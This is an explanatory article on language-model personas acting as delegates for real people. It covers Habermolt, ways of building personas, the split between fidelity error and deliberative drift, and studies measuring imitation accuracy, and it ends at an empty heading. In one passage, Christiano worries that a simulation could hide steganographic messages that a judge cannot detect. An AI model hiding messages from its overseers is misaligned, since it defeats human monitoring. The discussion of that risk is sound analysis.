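# Language-model simulations of people as delegates: imitation errors and value drift

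## What is a simulated delegate, and how is one made?

A simulated delegate is a language model's imitation of a real person, and its answers take the place of that person's own judgement. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If someone asks one "how would my sister vote on this?", the answer is a guess about the sister. If she has agreed that the guess will count as her vote, the imitation is her delegate. Researchers have used such imitations in place of survey respondents for some years, but systems that act on them in a real person's name are newer.

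*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Habermolt, a public website where groups work towards a shared position on a question. Users mostly don't take part in the deliberations themselves. Instead, each has an AI agent, a language model that can take actions on its own schedule, to deliberate for them. The agent first interviews its user in a chat and saves what seems worth keeping in a memory, a plain text document it carries into every later deliberation. The user also sets a "heartbeat" for how often the agent looks through the open deliberations. The agent joins only those for which it rates its memory of the user as sufficient. It then writes a short opinion, meant to express how the user would see the issue, and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a common position. It may also propose one itself. The site combines the rankings using the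 Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, and publishes the winner.

All of this can happen without the user knowing that the deliberation exists. A user who cares about a topic can instead send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them about that topic at greater length before it writes anything. Afterwards the user can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. They can also correct the agent's memory, which changes what it contributes from then on. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a second model scores as most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

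The founders, Low and Duys, warn in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that the interview shapes the opinion it records. Their example is whether to ban social media for people under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, and against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also chooses which subjects to skip, what to write down, and how to interpret vague replies. So interviewing the same parent on the same day could produce a memory that favours a ban or one that opposes it, and the agent would use that memory in every later deliberation.

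The user is the *principal*, the real person whose judgement the model stands in for. The *persona* is the character the language model answers as, in this case the user as the memory describes them. The persona becomes a *simulated delegate* once somebody acts on its answers in place of the principal's. For example, a persona is a delegate when it casts a ranking on Habermolt, but not when it fills in a practice questionnaire for a political scientist. Low and colleagues insist that the agents hold no perspectives of their own and that what they write is only a way to bring the user's perspective into the discussion.

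### What the language model contributes

A language model begins as a text predictor. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers run it over vast amounts of text, such as news articles, code and forum threads. They adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the text that came next. *The persona selection model*, a short public explanation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likens the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. To continue a quarrel between two strangers on a forum, the model has to produce what each of them would plausibly say, and they would say different things. Training on text therefore teaches a model to simulate characters, including real people, fictional people and robots from science fiction. Anthropic distinguishes these characters from the AI system that produces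 them. A character's motives can be discussed without supposing that the character exists, as people do with Hamlet.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, puts the idea as a formula. Let *c* be the text so far and *u* the next thing somebody writes. Let *z* stand for whatever lies behind the writing: the writer's identity, beliefs, desires and intentions. Then

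p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The integral averages the probability of a reply over everyone who might be writing, weighting each person by how likely they are to be the writer in this context. Kang therefore calls a pretrained model a "mixture of voices". If the context is only "I think the rent increase is", the mixture includes both landlords and tenants. If it also says that the writer is a retired bus driver who has rented in the building for thirty years, landlords get little weight. Building a persona by prompting means supplying enough context *c* to narrow *z* to the person one wants. Kang claims only that the model comes to behave as if it kept track of who is writing, not that it computes this integral internally.

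Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that earn high scores. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the longer post behind Anthropic's explanation, argues that this stage selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many the model learned in pretraining. On that view, a chatbot's user is still talking to a character. Anthropic is confident that this account explains an important part of how assistants behave and less confident that it explains all of it.

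Kang agrees that the character changes and regrets it, at least for this purpose. Post-training concentrates probability on people who talk like helpful assistants, who are a small share of people. Kang would build personas on models that have only been pretrained. Most people who want a persona instead instruct the finished assistant to play somebody.

### Ways to build a persona

A persona can be as short as one sentence, such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a slightly longer template. It opens with "You are roleplaying as the following person", lists attributes such as gender, age, politics, religion, education and income, and includes an instruction not to hedge or speak in generalities. If the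 person has already answered other questions, the template includes those answers too.

Without such answers, the prompt describes only a type of person and doesn't distinguish one 40-year-old Hispanic man from another. Anthis and colleagues add that a bare label can pull the model towards text *about* a group, such as a blog post on race, rather than text by one of its members. Some researchers instead imply the group with a name or a place, though names have other associations.

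A life story can describe a person more fully than a list of traits. Kang has a pretrained model write one in the first person, from a simple prompt such as "Tell me about yourself", and then puts the story before a survey question so that the model answers as the narrator. These "backstories" include facts such as age and home town, but the narrator's tone and choice of subjects also convey things that a list might omit. Because the narrators are invented, Kang has to match them to real survey respondents. Kang estimates how probable each demographic trait is for each narrator, then scores a match by multiplying the probabilities of the traits that the respondent has. Each respondent is therefore paired with the story of someone else who has similar demographics. That is good enough for studying a population, but a principal who wanted a delegate would have to supply their own story.

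Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built five simulations of each of 1,052 American adults, each from a different source: demographics, a paragraph the person wrote about themselves, survey answers, a two-hour interview, or the interview and survey together. An AI interviewer with a synthetic voice asked 99 scripted questions taken from the American Voices Project, a sociological project. The questions start with the story of the person's life and go on to subjects such as race and arrests. The interviewer also added about 82 follow-up questions on average. If a participant said "I am a dentist", it would move on to the next scripted question, but if they spoke fondly of nature in New Hampshire, it would ask about their favourite trails. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

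Making the main personas then took no training at all. The researchers put the record into the prompt of Claude Opus 5.5, a post-trained model, with an instruction to imitate the person and up to four survey questions at a time. They describe two processes by which the interview helps. Sometimes the model finds the answer in the transcript, perhaps in a reply about something else. At other times it infers one. A participant who mentions being enrolled in school has said nothing about a workplace supervisor, but a full-time student probably has no job and so probably no supervisor. Inference of this kind draws on the model's knowledge of students in general as much as on anything the participant said. (How often such personas get their person right is the subject of a later section.)

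Researchers often call a persona of this kind a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines one as built from a single person's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would. It notes that every twin is incomplete, because no set of inputs captures a whole person. It favours survey panels that question the same people for years. These show how a person's opinions changed over time, whereas an interview records them on a single day. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding emails, messages and social media posts, which people did not write for researchers.

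The remaining method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) distinguishes author-specific fine-tuning, which updates a model's parameters for one writer, from prompting with a few sample texts, which leaves the parameters unchanged. In an early case, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and also put ten philosophical questions to Dennett himself. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) paired excerpts from the work of each of thirty living authors with descriptions of their content, then trained GPT-4o to produce the excerpt when given the description and the author's name. Given a new description, the model can then write a passage that the author never wrote. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance*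 (2026) applies the method to speech, using transcripts that also mark timing and rhythm.

Most of this work is about imitating how a person sounds, but a delegate has to decide as the person would. A model could match someone's style perfectly and still get their opinion of a rent increase wrong.

A single fine-tuned model can also serve many principals. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the records and survey answers of some participants and tested it on others. The model learned how interviews and surveys generally relate to answers.

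### What an upload would copy, and what a model copies

An *upload* is a hypothetical running copy of a particular person's brain. Philosophers and forecasters use it as the limiting case of perfect imitation because it would copy the mechanism that produces the person's answers. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, would require mapping all the brain's circuits, with their more than 100 trillion connections, and understanding what each circuit does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and an adult fruit fly's brain about 140,000. Mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years.

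A wiring diagram of a nervous system is not an upload of it. When a diagram of the male fruit fly's central nervous system came out in 2026, people online connected it to video games, and Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that computers can now simulate entire small nervous systems, as well as simplified brains on the scale of a mammal's. These simplified brains are still some way from being copies of any particular individual's brain.

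Some models are trained to imitate one person. They learn regularities in what the person has written or said, which are stored in their parameters, mixed with what they learned from other people's text. A prompted persona, the kind that Habermolt's own agents use, doesn't change the model's parameters. The model works from a document about the principal, and with a different document it would answer as a different person.

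The difference between an upload and a trained or prompted imitation shows when a question comes up that the principal has never considered. The upload would run the process that the principal would have run, while the imitation has to extrapolate from the record and from what people in general tend to say. Even an upload might stop agreeing with its original after long reflection, which matters for plans that would use uploads to settle what people value.

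### From a bounded task to an open-ended value question

Delegates can do very different jobs. At one end of the range are *bounded tasks*, which are limited in scope, do limited harm if they go wrong, and usually have results that can be checked. One example is annotation, the labelling of data, for which researchers already use language models without any persona. Suppose a moderator wants ten thousand reader comments sorted into rude and acceptable by the moderator's own standard. The delegate sorts them, and the moderator rereads fifty to check the labels. A wrong label affects only one comment.

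Negotiation is a more demanding case. A delegate that negotiates a tenant's lease has to know which trade-offs the tenant would accept, such as how much extra rent a second year of security is worth. The delegate still handles only one lease, and the tenant can set a maximum rent beforehand or refuse to sign. But a poor bargain costs the tenant money, and it is hard to establish afterwards whether the tenant would have negotiated a better one.

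A delegate can have a narrow task and still make serious mistakes that are hard to check. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a proposal to fine-tune a model on a patient's own data so that, if the patient loses the capacity to decide, it can predict which treatment they would choose. They have not finished a detailed prototype. The proposal follows substituted judgement, a standard in medical ethics that whoever decides for a patient should try to decide as the patient would. The model only has to predict a choice between treatments, but a life may depend on the prediction, and a patient who never recovers cannot confirm it.

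At the far end of the scale are *open-ended value questions* about what a person wants, or ought to want, overall. Somebody might ask a delegate to write down what the principal's future should contain, including which work and which people, how to balance comfort against risk, and what to leave behind. The principal has no sample to reread or lease to refuse, and may never have worked out an answer to compare with the delegate's. The statement would then guide many later choices, possibly including how to instruct the next delegate.

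## How does a fidelity error differ from deliberative drift?

Suppose a parent asks a simulated delegate to think at length about whether to ban social media for children under 15, and the delegate ends up much more in favor of a ban than the parent is. The model may have imitated the parent badly, or the parent might have reached the same view after that much thought. The parent may have some reason to listen to the delegate if it accurately previews their own thinking, but little reason if it is a bad imitation.

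Some notation helps to keep the two apart. Let h(q,t) be the answer the principal would give to question *q* after thinking about it for time *t*, and let s(q,t) be the simulated delegate's answer after the same amount of thought. At *t* = 0 both answer straight away, so h(q,0) is the principal's view today. Both functions depend on the conditions, such as what the thinker may read, whom they may talk to and whether they get any sleep. A model can also write out an hour's worth of human reasoning in a minute, so *t* can't simply be clock time. It has to measure thought in some other way, perhaps by the number of arguments considered. Then

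s(q,t) − h(q,0) = [s(q,t) − h(q,t)] + [h(q,t) − h(q,0)]

The left side is the gap between the delegate's final answer and the principal's present view. The right side subtracts h(q,t) and adds it back, so the equation holds for any values. The difference s(q,t) − h(q,t) is the *fidelity error*, which is how far the delegate's answer lies from the one the principal would have reached. The difference h(q,t) − h(q,0) is *deliberative drift*, which is how far the principal would have moved, and it can be nonzero even when the delegate is a perfect copy with no fidelity error.

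In an invented example, views on the ban run from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for). The parent answers 60 today and would answer 70 after long thought. The persona answers 55 at once and 85 after long thought. The delegate's answer of 85 is therefore 25 points above the parent's present view, with 10 points due to drift (60 to 70) and 15 to fidelity error (70 to 85).

The fidelity error has two parts of its own. One is the *starting error*, the gap between persona and person before either has thought. The other is the persona's *extra movement*, which is how far the persona moved minus how far the person would have moved:

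s(q,t) − h(q,t) = [s(q,0) − h(q,0)] + ([s(q,t) − s(q,0)] − [h(q,t) − h(q,0)])

| | Short thought | Long thought | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Persona | 55 | 85 | +30 |
| Persona minus parent | −5 | +15 | +20 |

The 15-point error is a starting error of −5 points plus 20 points of extra movement. Someone who tested this persona only on quick answers would find its support for the ban 5 points too low and might well accept that. They would not learn that its support is 15 points too high after long thought.

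### Why the split is hard to observe

When *t* is long, a developer can run only the persona. If *t* is a year of undistracted thought about social media, the developer can have a model produce something of that length, but no parent will do it. The developer then knows the 60, the 55 and the 85, but not the 70.

Without the 70, we can't tell how much of the gap of 25 is drift and how much is fidelity error. If the parent would have ended at 85, all of it is drift and the imitation was perfect. If the parent would have stayed at 60, all of it is fidelity error. If they would have turned against the ban and ended at 40, the drift is −20 and the fidelity error is 45. Running the persona another thousand times would improve the estimate of s(q,t) but provide no information about h(q,t).

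Waiting for the parent to live through the year doesn't quite solve this either, because the year's events can change the parent too. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI "personality clones", calls it a category error to compare a clone's behaviour with what the original did six months later. Given the same six months again, the original would not have done exactly the same thing. Brunet would instead compare how likely the person and the clone are to give each possible response, given the person's history and the situation. On this account, the best clone diverges from the original in the way the original would have diverged from itself. But each person lives only one possible history, so anyone estimating those probabilities has to rely on a few repetitions and a model of the person, which may be wrong.

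### A two-by-two test

When *t* is an afternoon or a few days, people can do the thinking themselves. A researcher can ask a person and their persona the same question, give both the same material and the same chance to think, and then ask again. The four answers fill the four cells of the table above, and subtracting them gives the drift, the starting error and the extra movement.

Wali and Tayyab (2026) come close to this design in *Before You Poll with LLMs*. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered US voters answered a survey, read balanced briefings, deliberated and answered the survey again. They built a persona for each voter from 13 attributes, such as party, age and income, and questioned it with and without the briefing. One item asked how far, from 0 to 10, the voter agreed that "those people", meaning the other party's supporters, "just don't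 know enough". The voters' average was 5.97 in the first survey and 5.96 in the second. The average for personas run on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rose from 4.75 without the briefing to 6.03 with it.

The personas started 1.22 points too low and then moved 1.29 points too far up. These errors nearly cancelled, leaving the personas only 0.07 points from the people after the briefing. Comparing only the final answers would have made the imitation look excellent.

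A small gap from people's *present* view can also mislead. On whether the other side's supporters are "not thinking clearly", the voters softened from 6.03 to 4.61, while the GPT-5.1 personas went from 5.54 to 5.71. The personas' final answer was only 0.32 points below the voters' starting view, but 1.10 points above their final one.

These figures measure the parts only roughly. The voters had moderated group discussions and heard competing experts, whereas the personas in the main experiment read a briefing and replied with only a number. That difference may explain some of the apparent extra movement. The figures are also averages over many people. Across the five items about the other party, the voters' average shift was −0.21, but individual answers moved by about 2 points in one direction or the other. A delegate stands in for one person, so the four cells must contain that person's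 answers.

A matching answer at one value of *t* is also poor evidence of a match at a larger value. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built agents from the records of real respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the material and 59.2% after a three-day session. For agents run on Qwen-3.8-flash, the figures were 89.0%, 61.4% and, after a simulated debate, 43.0%. At the middle stage the agents were about 2 points from the panel, but they had fallen nearly 28 points while the panel had risen slightly. They kept falling and finished about 16 points below it.

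The test also needs a control for movement unrelated to the arguments. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefing with articles on chess, the history of pasta and similar subjects, personas on both GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still shifted by −0.75 on average. In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues asked agents the same survey questions again with no discussion in between, and 16% of the answers changed in their main model. If a persona moves 30 points after long thought but would have moved 10 after reading about pasta, we shouldn't attribute all 30 points to the thinking.

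Researchers can also design a study to remove the starting error. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded discussions among 2,788 Americans in groups of four, who privately rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after. They then gave each simulated participant the real person's demographics, opening opinion and reasons. Because the two start with the same opinion, any fidelity error at the end comes from a difference in how their opinions changed. Chuang and colleagues measure this for each person as the absolute difference between the agent's change of opinion and the human's.

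In one case, a participant started at 1, the strongest disagreement, on the claim that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and was still calling them very biased in the last round. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, started from the same opinion, but its output described a change of mind and it ended at 6. After the researchers fine-tuned it on human discussions, it ended at 1.

The extra movement could reflect better reasoning than the person would have managed. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, made this possible to check by using a card puzzle with a right answer. Each agent began with a real participant's answer from before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended unanimous, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups, or 95.6% when the model ran in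 its reasoning mode. Shao then replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, keeping the logic, and ran all 100 groups again. In reasoning mode, 74% of the simulated groups agreed on a wrong answer, so at least in that version, finding the solution does not explain most of the convergence.

### Drift is not always an error

Drift measures how far a person would move, not whether they should. The parent in the example might go from 60 to 70 after learning that most of their child's classmates already have accounts at age nine. They might move because a better argument makes them notice that their reasons for keeping alcohol from children apply here too. Or they might be tired of arguing with a relative who won't drop the subject, and say 70 just to end the conversation. The drift is 10 points in each case, and a delegate with no fidelity error would reproduce all three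 changes exactly, including the one caused by tiredness.

This is why the definition of h(q,t) needs stated conditions. A principal could ask for the answer they would give when rested, accurately informed and under no pressure. If the parent would reach only 66 in those conditions, the drift is 6. The persona's answer of 85 now contains a fidelity error of 19, although nobody has touched the persona. The split between drift and fidelity error therefore depends partly on a choice about which version of the principal's thinking the delegate is supposed to imitate. (Which changes of value deserve deference is a question for a later section.)

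People's answers also vary from day to day when nothing relevant has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants repeatedly over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney, and on controversial cases 10–18% of answers changed. If the parent's settled view is 65 but their answers vary by 5 points either way, they could answer 60 before the long thought and 70 after it without having changed their mind. With only one answer per question at each stage, a two-by-two test would count that as 10 points of drift. Researchers therefore have to ask both the person and the persona several times at each stage and compare the averages.

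### How close does a simulation have to be?

No simulation will have a fidelity error of exactly zero, so somebody has to decide how much error is tolerable. In *Faithful simulation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a writer on AI risk, considers this question for uploads. He imagines telling an advanced AI to scan a human brain and run it faster than the original. A brain is almost certainly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow, so even a superb copy would not give exactly the same output. The user wants to rule out errors like a slight skew in the AI's model of serotonin that turns the upload into a psychopath.

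Yudkowsky's answer is a definition in terms of use. Let D be the real process, here the person thinking, and S the simulation of it. S is adequate if using it for whatever one wanted D for gives nearly the same expected value:

| E[value from using S] − E[value from using D] | ≤ ε

where ε is a small loss that the user can accept. An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. One consequence is that no simulation is faithful or unfaithful in itself.

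The parent's delegate reached 85 where the parent would have reached 70. The effect of this error depends on how the score is used. If the delegate only casts a yes-or-no vote on the ban, and any score above 50 means yes, the error doesn't change the vote. If the score sets how much of a $100 donation goes to the campaign for a ban, the error misdirects $15. If the delegate signs the parent up as a campaign organiser whenever support passes 80, the error commits the parent to months of work they would have turned down.

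*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) makes a similar point about sales. A simulator could get the overall mix of decisions right while making real buyers too hesitant and everyone else too willing, because the two errors can cancel out. That simulator might be good enough for a sales forecast, but it would be a bad way to test a sales agent, whose job is to treat those two groups differently.

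Deciding which properties a copy must preserve also requires a value judgement. Yudkowsky points out that one could regard a brain as computing whether its synapses have fired an odd or even number of times. A simulation that got this wrong would be no worse, because nobody cares about the answer.

Ideally, the AI would check the simulation in small pieces, because running millions of whole simulated brains for a few seconds each to test them might amount to creating millions of people and killing them. Yudkowsky would therefore prefer a standard for single neurons and synapses, or at most for a couple of cortical columns (small blocks of brain tissue). But local errors that are each negligible can add up if they are all in the same direction. An error in one neuron might be smaller than thermal noise, but if every simulated synapse releases slightly too much serotonin, the result may be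 a different person. In a comment on the entry, Yudkowsky (2016) worries that tests on columns could miss cumulative differences that give the simulated person an 80% chance of schizophrenia.

The same arithmetic applies to a persona that reasons in steps. Suppose its reasoning about social media takes 100 steps, and each pushes the answer 0.2 points too far towards a ban. A reader who checked the steps one by one would have no reason to object to any of them, but together they add 20 points, which is all the extra movement in the example. If the pushes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical total would be about 2 points (0.2 times the square root of 100).

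### Can a judge tell the copy from the original?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require listing the important properties in advance. An adequate model should be hard to tell from the real system by its inputs and outputs alone. Christiano would set the level of difficulty by having the model's builder try to fool an equally competent judge. Some image generators are trained this way, with one network making pictures and another learning to distinguish them from real photographs. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses this kind of judge for imitations of people. The judge sees a user's history and two replies, one real and one generated, and rates which one the user wrote.

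Yudkowsky thought the approach promising but suspected that an equally smart judge might always find a difference, especially if the simulation was simplified enough to run at a useful speed. The test would then reject good and bad copies alike. Christiano agreed that this was a big problem, but not for every use, since a judge who sees only a single yes or no has very little information for detecting a difference.

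In the discussion on Arbital's *Faithful simulation* page, Christiano also worried that an equally smart judge may fail to notice that a simulation is bad. The example was steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. A copy could hide messages in its answers that the original would never have sent, and no judge would see them.

Both problems have counterparts in work on language models. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that trained classifiers identified GPT-4o-mini's conversations with perfect accuracy, while language-model judges scoring single turns ranked the same model first. Brunet converts a judge's accuracy into a "distinguishing advantage", |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a judge who is always right. The classifiers had an advantage of 1, the worst possible score for a simulator. A simulator that is easy to detect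 can still be useful for a given purpose, and Yudkowsky's definition concerns only the purpose.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on a particular person, with judges who knew him. The researchers built a chatbot to imitate the paper's lead author from ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues then chatted for up to ten minutes with him and the chatbot, without knowing which was which, about problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, an advantage of 0.3, but with so few rounds this result can't be distinguished from guessing.

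The cues the judges relied on matter more for a delegate. In an earlier set of games among people only, Wellyanto and colleagues asked the players how they had told a friend from an impostor. The players mostly mentioned word choice, typing habits, and signs of how conscientious or outgoing the writer was. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, so a chatbot that passed could still misjudge the opinions of the person it imitated. Human impostors also won 13 of their 30 rounds.

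A judge could instead focus on values and ask harder questions, but judging long deliberation would require samples of the original person's answers after long thought, and those are missing. There is little evidence even for ordinary conversation over longer periods. Brunet knows of no published study in which judges interacted with a clone of someone for weeks or months.

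## How closely do language models imitate particular people on short questions?

Researchers can measure the fidelity error directly on short questions, because the person can answer them too. Someone fills in a questionnaire, a persona built from other information about them fills in the same one, and the researcher compares the answers. The difference is the starting error, s(q,0) − h(q,0) in the notation above. Studies have done this with thousands of people. How good the results look depends heavily on what researchers compare the persona with.

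### Interviews and the General Social Survey

The best-known figure is 85%, from the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the interview study described earlier. Its 1,052 participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. When they answered the questions again two weeks later, they repeated their own answer 81.25% of the time. Personas given the interview transcripts matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. The 85% is 68.85 divided by 81.25, so it measures the personas' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency.

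Dividing by the retest figure adjusts for people's own inconsistency, but the resulting score can exceed 100%. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a persona that always gave the usual answer would match 90% of the time and score about 110%.

The latest version of the study uses a newer model and has different figures:

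| How the answer is predicted | GSS answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Persona from demographics | 60.4% |
| Persona from the interview | 69.4% |
| Persona from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

(Other accounts give still other numbers. *Synthetic Personalities*, for example, cites ratios of 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews plus surveys.)

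By the old ratio, the persona built from both the interview and the survey would score about 92%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75% without any knowledge of the person. A more informative measure is how much each persona closes the 20-point gap between the accuracy of that guess and the person's own consistency. A persona given the person's age, gender, race and politics closes about 5% of the gap, one given a two-hour interview closes half, and one given both the interview and the survey closes two thirds.

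Interviewees state their answers to about one in ten GSS questions and give some basis for inferring their answers to another four in ten. Much of the interview material is redundant. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The same interviews did not help with choices about money. Participants also played five economic games, including one in which a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of personas given both the interview and the survey were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 from those they had made earlier. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.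 If so, a delegate that negotiates a lease needs a record of the tenant's past bargains more than a transcript of their views on fairness.

### Right on average, wrong about the person

Suppose five tenants rate their support for a rent cap from 0 to 10, and three sets of personas try to reproduce their ratings.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve | Average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
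| Tenants | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | |
| Everyone typical | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Wrong people | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Right order, too high | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 2.0 |

The "everyone typical" personas have the smallest error, although they contain no information about any particular tenant. The "wrong people" personas reproduce the average and spread of the ratings, but Ana's delegate would vote as if she were twice as keen on the cap as she is. The "right order" personas have the largest error, but only they show which tenants support the cap more than others. Their ratings have a correlation of 1 with the tenants' ratings, compared with 0 for the "wrong people" personas.

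Many studies convert the error into an "accuracy" by dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. The three sets would then score 88%, 84% and 80%, which all sound respectable. A pollster who wants the average could use either of the first two rows of personas, but Ana could use neither.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a pattern close to the "everyone typical" row in real data. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They put each person's answers into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then invited the people back for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

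The personas' accuracy was 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only the person's demographics and 0.734 when given no information about them, while random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers helped more with telling people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their personas' answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. This is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

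### Guessing the typical person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, took this comparison further. They reanalysed those 19 studies and three other datasets, and predicted each person's answer with the average answer of the other participants. This beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites the original Twin-2K-500 personas as reaching about 87.7% of people's own retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation, the personas reached 89.0% and the average answer 92.6%. (The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which had not seen other people's answers to the question.)

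Perhaps the personas miss only what nobody could predict, such as a participant's mood that morning. Ahn and colleagues could check this because Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average for the question + person's general tendency + person's reaction to this question + noise

Some people give high answers to most questions, which is a general tendency. Someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro is showing reactions to particular questions. After removing each question's average, noise accounted for 38.8% of the variation, general tendencies for 6.4% and particular reactions for 54.8%. So most of the differences between people on these questions are stable, and most of the stable differences are specific to the question. The personas recovered about a tenth of these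 particular reactions, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers to the same questions.

The personas did much better on ten questions about which policies the participants supported. The particular reactions they recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation on those questions, compared with 0.4% on the others. A delegate that votes on policy may therefore be considerably better than these averages suggest, while one that picks a restaurant may be worse.

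The records probably contained some of the information that the language model missed. Using the same records, a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, explained 15.4% of the differences between people, while the language model explained 5.3%. The regression had an advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers to each question, but fine-tuning the language model on human answers didn't close the gap. In both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after fine-tuning, it recovered less of people's particular reactions afterwards. In another dataset, fine-tuned models did well on the studies used in training but about as badly as an untuned model on new ones. This may be why fine-tuning looks better in the work of Park and colleagues, who tested their model on new people but on the same kinds of task it was trained on.

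The best personas in that study, however, reflected the individual and not just a typical person. Park and colleagues compared each persona's answers with those of a "generic" persona, for which the model knew nothing about the person. The demographic personas matched the generic one on 75% of questions and their own person on only 61%. With the interview and survey added, the personas matched the generic one on 64% and their own person on 73%.

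These personas may have done so much better than those of Peng and colleagues because they used a newer model (Claude Opus 5.5 rather than GPT-4.1) or because they were asked different questions. Many GSS questions concern work, religion and family, which come up in any life story, whereas the 19 new studies covered subjects that few people mention unprompted, such as hiring algorithms. The questions probably matter more, because Peng and colleagues' results did not improve when they swapped in other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

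Averages can also be misleading on personality tests. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4 missed people's scores for openness to experience by 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But two smaller models missed by only 0.47 without seeing any posts, so beating random draws doesn't show that GPT-4 learned anything from them. Most people in the sample were very open, and a model that rates everyone as very open will usually be close. GPT-4's error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter, compared with 0.2 for the most open quarter.

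A correlation can overstate how well a persona imitates someone if it is calculated across questions instead of across people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds for several models on the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Most correlations across people answering the same question were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would give, but correlations across one person's answers to several questions were medium to large. Nearly everyone agrees more with "I try to be polite" than with "I enjoy cruelty", so any two people's answers will be somewhat similar.

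### Predicting groups

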